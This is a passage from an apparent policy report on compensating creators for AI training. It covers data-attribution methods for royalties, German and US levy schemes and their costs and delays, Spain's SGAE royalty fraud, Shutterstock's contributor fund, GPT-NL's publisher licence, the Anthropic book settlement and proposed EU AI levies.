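Under all these rules, unclaimed money tends to go to people the society has already identified. That may be better than leaving it in a bank account, but it gives the society less reason to search for the owners. In the EU, the members who vote on unclaimed money may benefit from it themselves, while its unidentified owners have no vote. An AI fund would face the same conflict of interest on a much larger scale, because so much text and imagery on the web carries no reliable information about its owner.

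### Paying for influence on an AI model

Most of the older rules for identifying and paying owners would carry over to AI, but counting uses would be much less informative. A developer may copy every document once and train on most of them a similar number of times. Payment in proportion to use would then be close to an equal payment per work or per word, regardless of how much each work contributed to the model. For example, the tenth copy of a news story may add almost nothing, while one clear manual may be the main source of a model's knowledge of a particular machine.

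Researchers therefore try to estimate how much each training item influenced a particular output. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, proposed dividing royalties by the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a joint gain. They score each combination of owners by how likely a model trained on those owners' works is to generate the output in question. More exactly, the score is the logarithm of that probability, measured against a model trained on none of their works. The Shapley value then averages what an owner adds to the score over every order in which the owners could join:

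owner's value = average of (score with the owner − score without the owner)

owner's share = owner's value ÷ sum of all owners' values

Negative values count as zero. Suppose a painter's works alone raise the score by 6, a photographer's alone by 2, and both together by 7. The painter adds 6 when joining first and 5 when joining second, an average of 5.5. The photographer adds 2 when joining first and 1 when joining second, an average of 1.5. So the painter gets 79 per cent of the royalty and the photographer 21 per cent.

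Averaging over the orders in which works could be added matters when the works overlap. If two agencies supply nearly identical archives, removing either one barely changes the model, so a simple removal test would pay both agencies almost nothing. The Shapley value splits the credit between them. Under this method, however, an owner might gain by fraudulently submitting the same data several times under different names.

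Wang and colleagues tested the method on images, with four owners, and on text, with five. When a model produced a painting in the style of Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso or Rembrandt, the painter it imitated got the largest share. When a model whose four paid brands did not include Coca-Cola was prompted for a Coca-Cola logo, the method gave the four brands nearly equal shares. The researchers consider this sensible because no brand had a special claim, but a fund using the rule would pay all four for an output that had little to do with them.

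The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. An exact calculation needs a model for every combination of owners, which means 16 models for four owners and more than a million for 20. Wang and colleagues expected the method to work best with a handful of owners and warned that shares for very small owners would be noisy. Later researchers have found ways to estimate Shapley values during a single training run, but Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, still considers the approach practical only for sharing revenue among a few major data providers.

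For larger collections, most methods avoid retraining. They compare the change that a training item would make to the model's parameters with the change that would make a given output more likely, and give the item a high score if the two are similar. These methods need much less computation, but they can fail badly when many documents contain the same information. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a language model invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents had supplied each one. A widely used method called TRAK found about 90 per cent of the right documents when there was one document per fact, but fewer than 10 per cent when there were 50. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 per cent.

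Part of the problem was that the methods averaged their scores over whole documents, although only a few words contained the fact. Yu and colleagues changed the formula and counted only the highest-scoring words, which raised the success rate of several methods by 35 to 72 percentage points. This is substantial progress in tracing facts, but tracing a style or way of arguing is harder to test because there is no short list of correct answers.

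A few training items can also appear to influence nearly everything. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026) cites several studies that found this pattern and linked it to unusual items and items that the model predicts poorly. A fund that paid by influence scores could send large sums to the owners of such items. The choice of method for estimating influence also matters. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites a benchmark on which no method was best at every task.

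The most direct test of royalties comes from music. In *What's a Credit Worth?*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained an audio model on the catalogues of 22 artists, then trained 22 more versions, each without one artist, to measure how much each catalogue contributed. They compared these measurements with estimates from two methods that need less computation. At most one artist's estimate was precise enough for a royalty to work better than a fixed fee, and for up to six artists the estimates moved in the opposite direction from the true contribution. In a second experiment, with 100 artists and a model that generates written melodies and harmonies, no artist's estimate was precise enough.

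Zhang and colleagues calculate the royalty rate by dividing the informativeness of the score, which normally runs from 0 (worthless) to 1 (perfect), by the creator's aversion to risk. At the precision they measured for a typical artist, and with a risk aversion of 2, the rate is about 2 per cent of the revenue credited to that artist, and a fixed fee makes up the rest of the payment. They estimate that closing half the gap to perfect attribution would require a signal 25 to 40 times stronger relative to the noise.

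The researchers' case for royalties also depends on the goals they chose. In their model, a platform that cares only about profit always prefers a fixed fee. They arrive at royalties because they also value matching pay to contribution. The fixed fee equals what the creator could earn without licensing. Under a compulsory levy, creators can't refuse to license their work, so the law would have to base flat payments on something else.

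Developers can also affect the scores. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary training choices can reduce the share of credit that authors receive.

Nevertheless, STIM's first AI licensee, the start-up Songfox, already uses an attribution tool called Sureel to trace its songs back to human works (Desmarais, 2025). According to CISAC's *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence*, the tool can trace each output to the works that influenced it. STIM is more cautious and tells its members that attribution is relatively new and untested. If the results are unreliable, STIM will divide the income from generated songs according to how the AI service used the works in training.

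For now, attribution seems more promising for dividing money among a few large groups than among millions of individuals. A fund might use it instead of surveys to set the shares of music, news and books, and let each society pay its members under an ordinary distribution key. Even that would go well beyond Wang and colleagues' text experiment, which used a model with 410 million parameters and added the five owners' data only after the model's initial training.

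## What levy distribution has achieved and where it has failed

The German societies' accounts show roughly what a levy pays, although they are better for estimating averages than medians. VG WORT is the most useful example because device levies supply about half of its income. In 2025 it paid €158.1 million to 142,539 recipients, an average of about €1,100 each. Payments differ widely between authors and publishers, and between kinds of writing.

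| Field | Authors paid | Average per author | Publishers paid | Average per publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio and television | 21,164 | €1,200 | 626 | €2,800 |
| Texts on the internet | 47,713 | €823 | 368 | €26,800 |
| Academic books and articles | 38,523 | €624 | 1,132 | €13,400 |
| Copying of newspapers and magazines | 16,090 | €466 | 151 | €9,200 |
| Fiction and other general books | 55,502 | €142 | 1,980 | €1,900 |

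Across the five fields, publishers received 24 per cent of the money. The total includes some income from library lending and public performance. Many authors appear in more than one row of the table, and a publisher's payment covers the work of many authors, so the gap between the two averages is weak evidence of unfairness.

The typical author probably gets much less than the average, because a few popular writers usually take a large share, as they do under Britain's Public Lending Right. But some of VG WORT's payments hardly depend on popularity. It pays a standard amount for each academic book, which came to €1,818 for the authors in 2025, and €3.50 for each page of an article.

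These amounts are hard to predict. A year earlier the same book would have earned €1,100 and the same page €1.35. Payments for general books instead fell from €33.5 million in 2024 to €11.7 million in 2025, because the 2024 figure included large back payments.

Musicians get less from levies. GEMA's *Jahr 2025* reports 103,094 members. If GEMA had divided its €50.6 million of private-copying income equally among them, each would have received about €490 before costs. The real average must be lower because composers abroad are also entitled to a share.

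*Private Copying and Fair Compensation* (Kretschmer, 2011) reproduces the 2009 earnings of six Belgian music authors, which an artists' lobby group called Younison had collected from their royalty statements. The most successful, with 650,000 records sold, received €582 from the levy, and the other five received between €27 and €65 each. The top earner received 71 per cent of the group's levy money and 74 per cent of its total royalties, so the levy barely changed the inequality between them. Six people chosen by a lobby group can't represent a profession. Even so, there should be an explanation for why levies made up 4 per cent of the Belgian collecting society's revenue but at most 0.65 per cent of any of these authors' income.

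### How long the money takes

VG WORT pays out each year's receipts in the following year. It made its main payments for 2024 between 27 June and 5 December 2025, so money received in January 2024 was paid out between 17 and 23 months later. GVL pays performers and record producers in instalments. Its payment calendar for producers, *Verteilplanung Hersteller\*innen 2026* (2025), schedules both the first payment for 2025 and the final payment for 2022 in 2026.

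New rights to payment take much longer to produce any money. German universities have to pay for the texts they put online for their students, but VG WORT received nothing for this in 2024 or 2025. It took the federal and state governments to arbitration in late 2020, and the two sides reached a deal early in 2026 that covers use since 2017. If the finance ministers approve the deal, VG WORT expects the first money in 2027, when some authors will have waited ten years. A German law of 2021 also entitles authors to payment from upload platforms such as YouTube. That claim is still in arbitration and the courts and had brought in nothing by the end of 2025.

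Both delays began before any society had to decide which author to pay. Better records of use would not necessarily have shortened them, because the societies first had to get the users to pay. An AI levy could easily meet the same resistance from developers, whose legal budgets are far larger than a university's.

### Money that stays in the account

VG WORT's *Transparenzbericht nach § 58 VGG für das Geschäftsjahr 2025*, the transparency report that German law requires, shows €215.7 million held for distribution at the end of 2025. That is more than a year's income, but about €130 million of it had come in during 2025 and was due for payment in 2026. The total has fallen from €271.1 million at the end of 2023 and €243.4 million at the end of 2024.

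The older money remains unpaid for several reasons. The lawsuit over editors and the science fund has frozen about €31 million. VG WORT holds about another €11.4 million, just over 5 per cent of the total, in reserve for text owners it has yet to identify or find. More than half of this reserve, €6.4 million, is for people whose writing appears in school anthologies, which is three times what schoolbook publishers paid in for the whole of 2025. Anthologies normally print the author's name beside the text, so a name alone is evidently not enough to get someone paid.

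Small sums can go undistributed for even longer. Libraries pay to show digitised works on reading terminals, but so few have joined the scheme that VG WORT received only €2,143 in 2025. It still holds €100,270 that it received for this use in 2009.

One of the unpaid sums comes from text mining, a use very close to AI training. Until 2021, German law required payment when researchers mined protected texts by computer. VG WORT set aside €395,600 from this source in 2024 and had paid out none of it by the end of 2025. The amount is far too small to divide among everyone whose texts researchers may have mined.

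### Payments across borders

Societies in different countries collect for each other's members. VG WORT received €16.6 million from abroad in 2025, 11 per cent of its income, mostly from the EU and Switzerland. At the end of the year it had yet to pass on €6.0 million from foreign societies, almost half of it from Italy. A year earlier the figure was €2.4 million. GEMA's *Auf einen Blick*, a summary of its accounts, lists €90.4 million from abroad.

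In the other direction, VG WORT sent €923,924 in lump sums for academic copying to foreign societies, mainly in the United States and Britain. It distributed €39.2 million in the academic field that year. The foreign amount seems low, because German researchers read a great deal of work by foreign authors. But some foreign authors may claim from VG WORT directly, and nobody has a complete record of what German academics copy. Whether foreign authors receive a fair share would matter far more for an AI fund, since a training corpus draws on websites from all over the world.

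### What administration costs

The broadest recent survey of administrative costs appears in *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), which the European Parliament's policy department commissioned. Peukert listed 163 collecting societies in the EU and searched for their latest accounts. He obtained figures for 19, although he names only 18. Their administrative costs averaged 10.1 per cent in 2024.

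Peukert used each society's published cost ratio if it had one. Otherwise he used the percentage the society deducted before distributing money or, failing that, its administrative spending divided by its collections. These measures can give different results for the same society in the same year. VG WORT's published figure for 2025 is 9.0 per cent, which is its costs, minus certain administrative income, as a share of domestic receipts. Including foreign receipts lowers the figure to 8.0 per cent. Without subtracting the administrative income, it is 10.8 per cent of domestic receipts.

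Peukert gives no range for costs, but two societies in his sample reported very different figures for 2024: 8.1 per cent at VG WORT and 14.9 per cent at GEMA. (GEMA's ratio fell to 14.1 per cent in 2025.) The sample leans towards large music and text-copying societies in western Europe. It covers 40 per cent of the societies in Germany and 38 per cent in France, but less than 15 per cent in most countries outside the top five. It barely covers film, record producers, visual artists and press publishers. This is a serious gap for an AI fund, which would have to pay for images and news, among other things.

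Administrative costs also vary with the source of the money. VG WORT calculates its costs at 10.1 per cent for text copying and 6.5 per cent for library lending. Costs can accumulate as money passes from one body to another, for example from ZPÜ to VG WORT, and a foreign society may make a further deduction before paying its own member.

Peukert assumes a running cost of 10 per cent in an economic model of AI licensing. That seems reasonable for an established society with a membership list and decades of practice, but it is probably too low for a new fund that has to find millions of people who have never registered a work.

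### Do levies make devices more expensive?

Device manufacturers have long argued that levies distort prices and hurt consumers. Kretschmer lists several studies from both sides of the debate and names their sponsors. An alliance of technology companies campaigning for levy reform paid for one by the consultancy Nathan Associates in 2006, and Nokia paid for one by Oxera in 2011. The European umbrella group of authors' societies commissioned one from EconLaw in 2007. Kretschmer judges that many such studies reached the conclusions their sponsors wanted, although several contain usable data.

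Britain's Economic and Social Research Council funded Kretschmer's work, and the UK Intellectual Property Office commissioned and published the report. He checked the levy rates with HP and Apple, two opponents of levies, but collected the prices independently. In April 2011 he recorded the lowest prices he could find for several products in 20 countries, some with levies and some without. He then compared each price with the total of levy and VAT. The correlation was weak for an HP inkjet printer (0.29) and strong for the 64-gigabyte iPod Touch (0.84), on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Kretschmer concluded that printer makers and shops seemed to absorb the levy, whereas Apple could pass its taxes on to customers.

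The iPod result is weaker than it looks because VAT is a percentage of the price. A more expensive iPod carries more VAT, so part of the correlation would exist even if levies had no effect. A cruder comparison of average prices avoids this problem. The iPod cost €356 on average in the nine European countries with a levy on it and €351 in the six without one. The average levy was about €9. Sweden had the highest levy (€19.40) and the highest price (€459), but Norway had the second-highest price and no levy.

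The result for printers also depends on the model. The inkjet cost €68 in both Germany and Britain, although Germany charged a €12 levy. After tax and levy, the German seller kept €47 and the British seller €57, which fits Kretschmer's conclusion. But the prices he recorded for a laser printer suggest the opposite. This printer cost about €174 online in Germany and Austria, where the levies were €40 and €37, and an average of €139 in the ten European countries that charged no levy on it. Buyers in Germany and Austria thus seem to have paid most of the levy. Belgium fits neither pattern, since the printer cost only €131 online there despite a €57 levy.

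Collecting societies reply that manufacturers set prices by what buyers in each market will pay, whether or not there is a levy. Their main example is Spain, which abolished its device levy in 2012 and compensated rightsholders from the state budget instead. In February 2014 the European Parliament agreed with them in a resolution stating that device prices did not vary with levy rates and that abolition had not made devices cheaper in Spain. But the resolution was a parliamentary vote, not an economic study, and a small effect would be hard to detect while electronics prices were changing for other reasons.

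On this evidence, a levy of a few euros makes little visible difference to the price of an expensive device, but a levy worth a quarter of the price sometimes does. The societies' position is therefore stronger for phones than for office printers. Kretschmer's comparison covers only one month, 15 years ago, and can't separate the levy's effect from other differences between countries.

### Night-time music in Spain

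The best-known failure in distribution involved SGAE, Spain's main society for composers and other authors. The money came from television licences, not a levy, but levy schemes that use broadcasts to estimate private copying can have the same problem.

Spanish TV channels broadcast overnight music programmes that hardly anyone watched. SGAE's rules gave this music too much credit for airtime and penalised it too little for its small audience. According to investigators, some members exploited this by registering cheap new pieces and lightly altered arrangements of out-of-copyright works, some of them under the names of relatives or other stand-ins. The channels then played the music, sometimes so quietly that viewers could barely hear it.

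Several of the channels had a reason to cooperate, because their own music-publishing companies claimed the publisher's share of the royalties and they could recover part of the fee they had paid to SGAE. The Spanish press called the arrangement *la rueda*, the wheel. According to widely reported estimates, night-time programmes with about 1 per cent of the audience came to generate as much as 70 per cent of SGAE's television music royalties. Police searched the society's offices in June 2017, and investigators estimated that the scheme had produced about €100 million between 2006 and 2011.

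SGAE had records of which pieces the channels had broadcast and for how long, but its distribution key gave too little weight to whether anyone was listening. Its register of works also didn't reliably establish who had written a piece or whether an arrangement contained anything new. Reform was slow because the members who profited could vote on the rules. Spanish law has limited the share of night-time music since 2018, and CISAC suspended SGAE for a year in 2019.

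An AI fund that paid for each document in a training corpus would encourage a cheaper version of the same fraud. A fraudster would need only a website that crawlers visit and a language model to fill it with text, rather than a television channel.

### The American home-recording fund

The United States has had a levy since the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Under this law, consumers may make home copies of music without being sued. In return, makers and importers of digital audio recorders pay 2 per cent of the device's wholesale price, normally up to $8, and those who sell blank digital audio media pay 3 per cent. The Copyright Office collects the money. The Act then divides each $100, before costs, as follows:

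- $38.40 to the owners of sound recordings, usually record companies;
- $25.60 to featured artists;
- $2.67 to session musicians and backing singers;
- $16.67 to songwriters;
- $16.67 to music publishers.

The fund never raised more than a few million dollars a year, because Congress had designed it for digital tape and similar formats that few Americans bought. The Act covers devices made or marketed mainly for recording music, but not general-purpose computers. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, fell outside the Act because it copied music from a computer's hard disk. The iPod and the smartphone were exempt from the levy for the same reason. In 2020 another appeals court excluded hard disks in car stereos because they held software and other data besides music.

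Distribution was slow even though there was little to distribute. Under the Act, record sales or broadcasts can serve as a proxy for home copying. To be paid, claimants must file in January or February, directly or through an organisation. Most organisations settled their claims to the songwriters' and publishers' money for 1992 to 1994, but two songwriters disputed their shares and the case went to arbitration. The arbitrators used sales figures to award the two songwriters tiny fractions of 1 per cent, and the Librarian of Congress issued the final decision in February 1997.

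The levy's problems came mostly from the law's narrow definition of a recorder. Better records of home copying might have made the division of the money fairer, but they couldn't have raised any from devices that the law exempted. Germany's levy has lasted better because its law covers any type of device that people use for copying, including phones.

### Stars and intermediaries

The cultural economist Ruth Towse reviewed the economic research on copyright. In a 2006 passage that Peukert quotes, she strongly suspected that copyright mainly benefited the "humdrum" side of the cultural industries, meaning the businesses, rather than creators. She added that artists other than the top few stars got relatively little, however much money collecting societies took in. Towse was writing about copyright as a whole, of which levies are only a small part.

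The share of a levy that goes to intermediaries is largely a political choice. The American Act gives record companies and publishers 55 per cent. At VG WORT, publishers get about 24 per cent in the five fields above, after authors went to court over the publishers' share. So Towse's suspicion fits the American fund much better than the German one.

Whether levies mainly enrich a few stars depends on the distribution key. Keys based on sales or airplay reproduce the inequality of the market, as they did for the six Belgians. Flat payments avoid this, though they have other drawbacks. VG WORT makes a standard payment for academic books, and 38,523 academic authors shared in that field's money in 2025.

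How much these sums help depends on what else the recipient earns. A University of Glasgow survey commissioned by the British authors' society ALCS found that authors who spent most of their working time writing earned a median of £7,000 from it in 2022. German writers may earn more, but the average VG WORT payment of €823 for internet texts would help someone on that kind of income considerably. And €1,818 may well exceed the royalties from a specialist academic book. But Kretschmer doubts that levy payments as small as those to the Belgian songwriters influence anyone's decision to write new music.

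Some professional writers gain more from the money VG WORT deducts for welfare than from their individual payments. Its pension fund paid €4.9 million to 1,575 authors in 2025, an average of about €3,100 each. Full-time freelance authors aged 50 or over can apply for a single grant of up to €10,000 towards a private pension. The fund's income depends mainly on library lending, so a larger device levy would not automatically increase it.

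## Funds that already pay for training data

A few schemes already pay creators because an AI company trained on their work or copied it. The largest came from a lawsuit, and the others are based on contracts. Payments range from less than a cent per image to about $3,000 per book.

### Shutterstock's Contributor Fund

Shutterstock sells stock photographs, illustrations, video and music that outside contributors upload. Since 2021 it has also sold datasets of this material, with captions and keywords, to companies that train AI models. According to the rules of its compensation fund, last updated in October 2024, contributors get an average of 20 per cent of what the company earns from these sales. Each contributor's share depends on how much of their material is in the purchased datasets. If, for example, a customer paid $1 million for two million images, contributors would share $200,000,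 or 10 cents an image, and a photographer with 500 images in the dataset would get $50. The amount doesn't depend on how well the pictures sell in the ordinary shop or how much they improve the customer's model.

Shutterstock includes contributors in the scheme unless they opt out. It added the opt-out setting in January 2023, 18 months after it launched the datasets, and the setting applies only to future datasets. Until then, the company relied on a clause in its terms of service that let it develop new products.

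The best available evidence on payments is old. PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023) reports a median payment of $0.0069 per image, based on the photographer Robert Kneschke's analysis. At that rate, a portfolio of 1,000 images would earn $6.90. Kneschke multiplied the median by the 615 million images in Shutterstock's library and got about $4.24 million. This total is uncertain, because a few large payments could pull the average well above the median, and some images may have earned nothing. If contributors were already getting 20 per cent of dataset sales, the total would imply sales of about $21 million.

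Shutterstock keeps an internal database of every item in every dataset, which it uses to calculate payments. Contributors see only a sum in their earnings summary, not which images earned it or which customers paid it. Customers never learn who the contributors are. This record is fairly complete, but neither contributors nor AI developers can check it. It links each image to a dataset but does not necessarily show which models the customer trained on it.

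Chaimanowong warns that paying by volume may also encourage people to upload large numbers of AI-generated images to increase their share, unless the platform can reliably detect them. Since June 2023, Shutterstock has accepted some material only for use in datasets, which may make such uploads easier.

### GPT-NL and the Dutch news publishers

GPT-NL is a Dutch and English language model. The research organisation TNO is developing it with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research, on a public starting budget of €13.5 million. The developers use only data that they have positive permission to use, such as government records, openly licensed texts and archives licensed from their owners. They don't train on pages crawled from the open web, although Article 4 would let them copy those whose owners haven't opted out. They also exclude Wikipedia.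 Its licence requires anyone who adapts the text to share the result on the same terms, and the developers feared this would force them to release the model as open source. Paul Keller thinks this fear is almost certainly mistaken (*GPT-NL respects copyright*, Open Future, 2026).

GPT-NL's most important licence is with NDP Nieuwsmedia, the association of Dutch commercial news publishers. In *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025), TNO announced that the association's members would supply articles from more than 30 national and regional titles. TNO expected this to double the model's supply of high-quality Dutch text.

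The publishers received nothing in advance. Licensing the data up front would have cost millions of euros, according to project slides available as Marketing OGZ's *GPT-NL-bouwen aan een soeverein en eerlijk taalmodel voor Nederland* (2025). The project instead promises data owners 50 per cent of the revenue from commercial licences and keeps the other half for further development. Owners can take their share as money or as access to the model. News publishers must share the 50 per cent with the other data providers. Under the published rules, it applies to net revenue, so some costs are presumably deducted first.

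The contract also covers what happens when an owner changes their mind after training, a problem any AI fund will face. TNO's *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026), a progress report from February, says the team can't retrain the model for every request. If a provider withdraws, the project either takes steps to keep the provider's content out of the model's answers or keeps paying until a new version replaces the model. The same rules apply to every provider, and the project publishes them.

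GPT-NL has had little revenue to share so far. Five pilots began in February 2026. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* reports that the Dutch interior ministry is financing three of them and that the other two participants are TNO and the NFI, which helped to build the model. Participants pay for staff time and licensing. The project planned to launch on the wider market in the second half of 2026 but had not yet set a price. TNO's progress report mentions no payments to publishers.

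Future revenue depends on how good the model is, and the early results are poor. *Training Pipeline* (de Oliveira Filho, Barkhof et al., 2025) reports TNO's own scores for the 26-billion-parameter GPT-NL model before fine-tuning. The model scored 2 on a test of general knowledge in Dutch, on which random guessing earns about 0 and a perfect model would earn 100. It scored −2 for common-sense reasoning in Dutch and 51 for reading comprehension, but 90 for judging whether Dutch book reviews were positive or negative.

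Keller compared these results with those of Apertus, a Swiss model whose developers did use the open web but removed pages whose owners had opted out. Its eight-billion-parameter version, less than a third of GPT-NL's size, scored 41 on the same knowledge test. It also did better on the Dutch tests of reading comprehension, grammar and summarisation. TNO's engineers call GPT-NL's summarisation score of 61 acceptable, whereas Keller describes it as effectively the bottom of the scale.

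Keller concludes that the project's refusal to use the open web is holding the model back. He concedes that the comparison with Apertus isn't a controlled experiment, since Apertus had a larger and different corpus and the models differ in other ways. TNO's engineers offer a partial explanation, that their model does poorly on multiple-choice tests because it has to answer with a single letter. Those tests may therefore understate the model's knowledge, but the answer format can't explain the gap in reading comprehension, where the model writes out its answer. The shortage of Dutch text probably matters a good deal. Edwin Rijgersberg, a former NFI project leader for GPT-NL, puts the Dutch part of the corpus at under 55 billion tokens (pieces of words), while a single public web-crawl dataset contains more than 150 billion.

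The project has since defended its aims, though without naming Keller. In Privacy First's *GPT-NL* (2026), a September article based on the team's account, the initiators say they aren't trying to compete with the largest international models. They see GPT-NL's strength in specialised uses for organisations that want control over their data. This is a fair answer to anyone who expected a Dutch rival to ChatGPT, but a weaker one to Keller, since Apertus is also a small public project. GPT-NL also has to perform well in those specialised uses. Its developers want it to answer questions from documents that the user supplies, but on tests of finding and combining information in texts of about 16,000 tokens, an earlier version averaged 0.70 out of 1, against 0.92 for Meta's Llama 3.1.

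Keller also argues that if the model can't compete, the contributors' half of the revenue amounts to ["50% of next to nothing"]. If GPT-NL earned €1 million a year in net licence revenue, its data providers would share €500,000, about 0.3 per cent of what VG WORT paid out in 2025. Keller points out that the arrangement already works much like a levy, with a common pot, a distribution key based on use and payments that depend on revenue. However, it can't collect from companies that never signed. Keller campaigns for a compulsory levy, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but he is right that a share of one weak model's revenue is poor compensation.

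The Auteursbond, the Dutch authors' union, says it is still unclear whether and how journalists and other authors will receive a share of any money paid to the publishers.

### The Anthropic book settlement

The largest sum by far is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay to settle a lawsuit brought by a group of authors. Anthropic had downloaded books from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. It settled after a federal judge held in June 2025 that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026.

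Under the settlement, authors and publishers give up only their claims over Anthropic's acquisition and copying of the listed books up to 25 August 2025, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement*. It is not a training licence, and they can still sue over later conduct or anything Claude writes. The Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) describes the pirated copies as training data for Claude, but Anthropic has stated that neither collection was in the training corpus of any model it released commercially. The payments don't depend on whether the books were used for training, because an owner qualifies if Anthropic downloaded the book and the book meets the other conditions.

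To qualify for payment, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and the owner had to have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. The registration also had to predate Anthropic's download or fall within three months of publication. These deadlines exist because American law generally allows fixed damages, without proof of loss, only for works registered in time. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million files, but the final list contains 482,460 works, partly because many of the files were duplicates. The registration rule also excluded many books, especially ones published only abroad.

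Authors could miss out on payment through no fault of their own. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) quotes an author who put the loss at $4,500 after a publisher failed to register three books. The owner of an unlisted book can still sue, but without timely registration a lawsuit may recover less than a lawyer would cost.

The commonly quoted figure of $3,000 per work is the whole fund divided by the number of works, rounded down. The lawyers first asked for 20 per cent of the fund and later for 12.5 per cent, but the judge awarded them about 6.8 per cent, or $101.56 million. That leaves about $2,900 for each listed work before administration costs are deducted. If the parties redistribute the money for unclaimed works, as they expect to, the amount could rise to nearly $3,200. Anthropic is paying in four instalments, the last due in September 2027. In late July 2026, the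 Authors Guild was waiting for a date for the first payments to authors.

Authors and publishers usually have to share this money. For most books, they can choose the default 50/50 split or follow the percentages in their contract. Educational works have no default, so the contract decides. A court-appointed official, Theodore Cheng, will settle disputes. Some authors quoted by Writer Beware are angry that publishers can take half. The author with the three unregistered books also has two registered ones, and half the money for those will go to the publisher that failed to register the others.

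To find the owners of the listed works, the administrator combined contact details from writers' organisations, the Authors Registry and more than 170 publishers. It sent notices to nearly 595,000 people and companies, and reached owners connected with 99.5 per cent of the works. Silicon Canals reports that owners had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3 per cent, by 16 April 2026. The remaining 41,970 include works that nobody claimed and works whose owners opted out to keep their right to sue, so opt-outs probably affected far fewer than 9 per cent of the works.

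### Licences negotiated for many owners at once

Collecting societies have begun to license AI training voluntarily. AI companies that take a licence from STIM, one such society, pay fees and a share of their revenue. It is unclear whether STIM has paid composers any of this income yet. Its first licensee is a start-up, so the sums may stay small for the same reason as at GPT-NL.

American news publishers have a similar arrangement through a trade association, but for a different use. Digiday's *News/Media Alliance signs AI licensing deal to unlock recurring RAG revenue* describes an agreement with the start-up Bria that any of the association's 2,200 members can join. Bria's business customers run internal chatbots that look up articles to answer employees' questions, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Publishers earn money based on how often the chatbots use their articles.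 thehuman2ai's *News/Media Alliance* (2026) adds that the deal began on 24 March 2026 and splits revenue equally between the two sides.

Software can log each article that a chatbot fetches, so Bria can produce something close to a traditional report of use. Training produces no such count of uses, which may be why STIM splits its training income equally among the licensed works.

| Scheme | Who pays | Who qualifies | Distribution key | Known payments | Records |
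|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock | Dataset customers | Contributors who haven't opted out | Volume supplied | Median of $0.0069 per image in 2023 | Internal list of items in each dataset |
| GPT-NL | Commercial licensees | Owners who sign a contract | Half of net licence revenue, shared by use | None reported | Contracts and metadata on protected works |
| Anthropic settlement | Anthropic | Owners of listed, registered books | Equal amount per work | About $3,000 per work due, before fees | List of works and claims |
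| STIM | AI music companies | Owners of licensed songs | Equal per work for training, attribution for output | None reported | Licensed works and attribution scores |
| Bria | Business customers | News publishers who join | Frequency of use | None reported | Log of articles used |

### What a compulsory levy could borrow

None of these schemes shows what the right rate for a levy would be. The settlement pays more than 400,000 times as much per book as Shutterstock's median per image. A corpus of ten billion documents would cost $69 million at Shutterstock's rate and $30 trillion at the settlement's. A book is much longer than a typical web page, but most of the gap exists because Anthropic was facing damages of at least $750 per work and potentially far more, while Shutterstock's customers were buying pictures in bulk from a willing seller. The settlement is a particularly bad guide to the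 price of a levy because a levy would compensate for lawful use.

The settlement shows that an administrator can reach almost all owners when a good register exists and each work is worth thousands of dollars. But the registration rule had already excluded the books whose owners were likely to be hardest to trace. A fund for the whole web would start without such a register and could not afford to send letters about ten-cent payments.

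Shutterstock is the better model for small sums. It can pay a fraction of a cent per image because every contributor already has an account, and it adds up the earnings from thousands of images before making a payment. A levy could pay creators through blogging services, photo sites and publishers in the same way. It would have to give creators a right to see the underlying records, which Shutterstock doesn't offer. It still wouldn't reach anyone who publishes on their own website.

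GPT-NL's experience supports charging many developers at once, so that creators don't depend on the success of one model. But the evidence comes from owners who agreed to take part. The publishers who joined GPT-NL could negotiate safeguards against the model reproducing their articles, and they can leave. Their participation offers little evidence of how owners would react to a levy that took away the right to refuse.

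Two smaller rules would transfer more easily. The settlement's default equal split, with an official to hear disputes, would spare a fund from examining millions of publishing contracts, although legislators would have to decide whether half is fair to authors. GPT-NL's practice of paying until a new version replaces the old one would suit a levy on revenue, because a developer can keep earning money from a work for years after copying it.

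## Proposed AI levies: who would pay, how much and to whom

An AI levy has to specify what makes a company owe money, such as training a model, selling access to it or generating a song with it. That choice determines which country's law applies and which companies pay. The rate matters just as much, but most proposals don't give one.

### Charging for the training itself

According to a summary by infojustice, the copyright scholar Christophe Geiger wants the EU to charge for AI training by replacing the Article 4 opt-out with a compulsory payment for commercial text and data mining, which would go directly to authors. Geiger developed the plan with Vincenzo Iaia, and *Remuneration for use of works in text and data mining* (Flisak, 2025) names it as one of three that deserve special attention. Like the levy on copy shops, the plan charges whoever does the copying.

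A European charge on AI training could miss the largest developers and fall mainly on companies that train in Europe, because copyright law generally applies only within a country's borders. *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an example that Germany's justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, gave in a speech on 9 November 2026. When GEMA sued the music generator Suno in Munich, the court applied American law to the training that took place in the United States. Proof is also difficult, because rightsholders can usually show that a model used their work only if recognisable parts of it appear in the output.

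Most newer proposals would therefore apply the levy only once a model reaches European customers. The EU's AI Act already covers foreign training in a similar way, by barring models from the EU market if their developers ignored opt-outs.

### Charging for access to models

Open Future, the think tank where Paul Keller works, published the most detailed of these plans, *Sharing the Value of AI training*, on 10 November 2026. Under the plan, a company would owe money once it commercially supplied access on the EU market to a model trained on publicly available content. It would pay a percentage of its EU revenue from that access into a single EU fund, wherever it was based or had trained the model.

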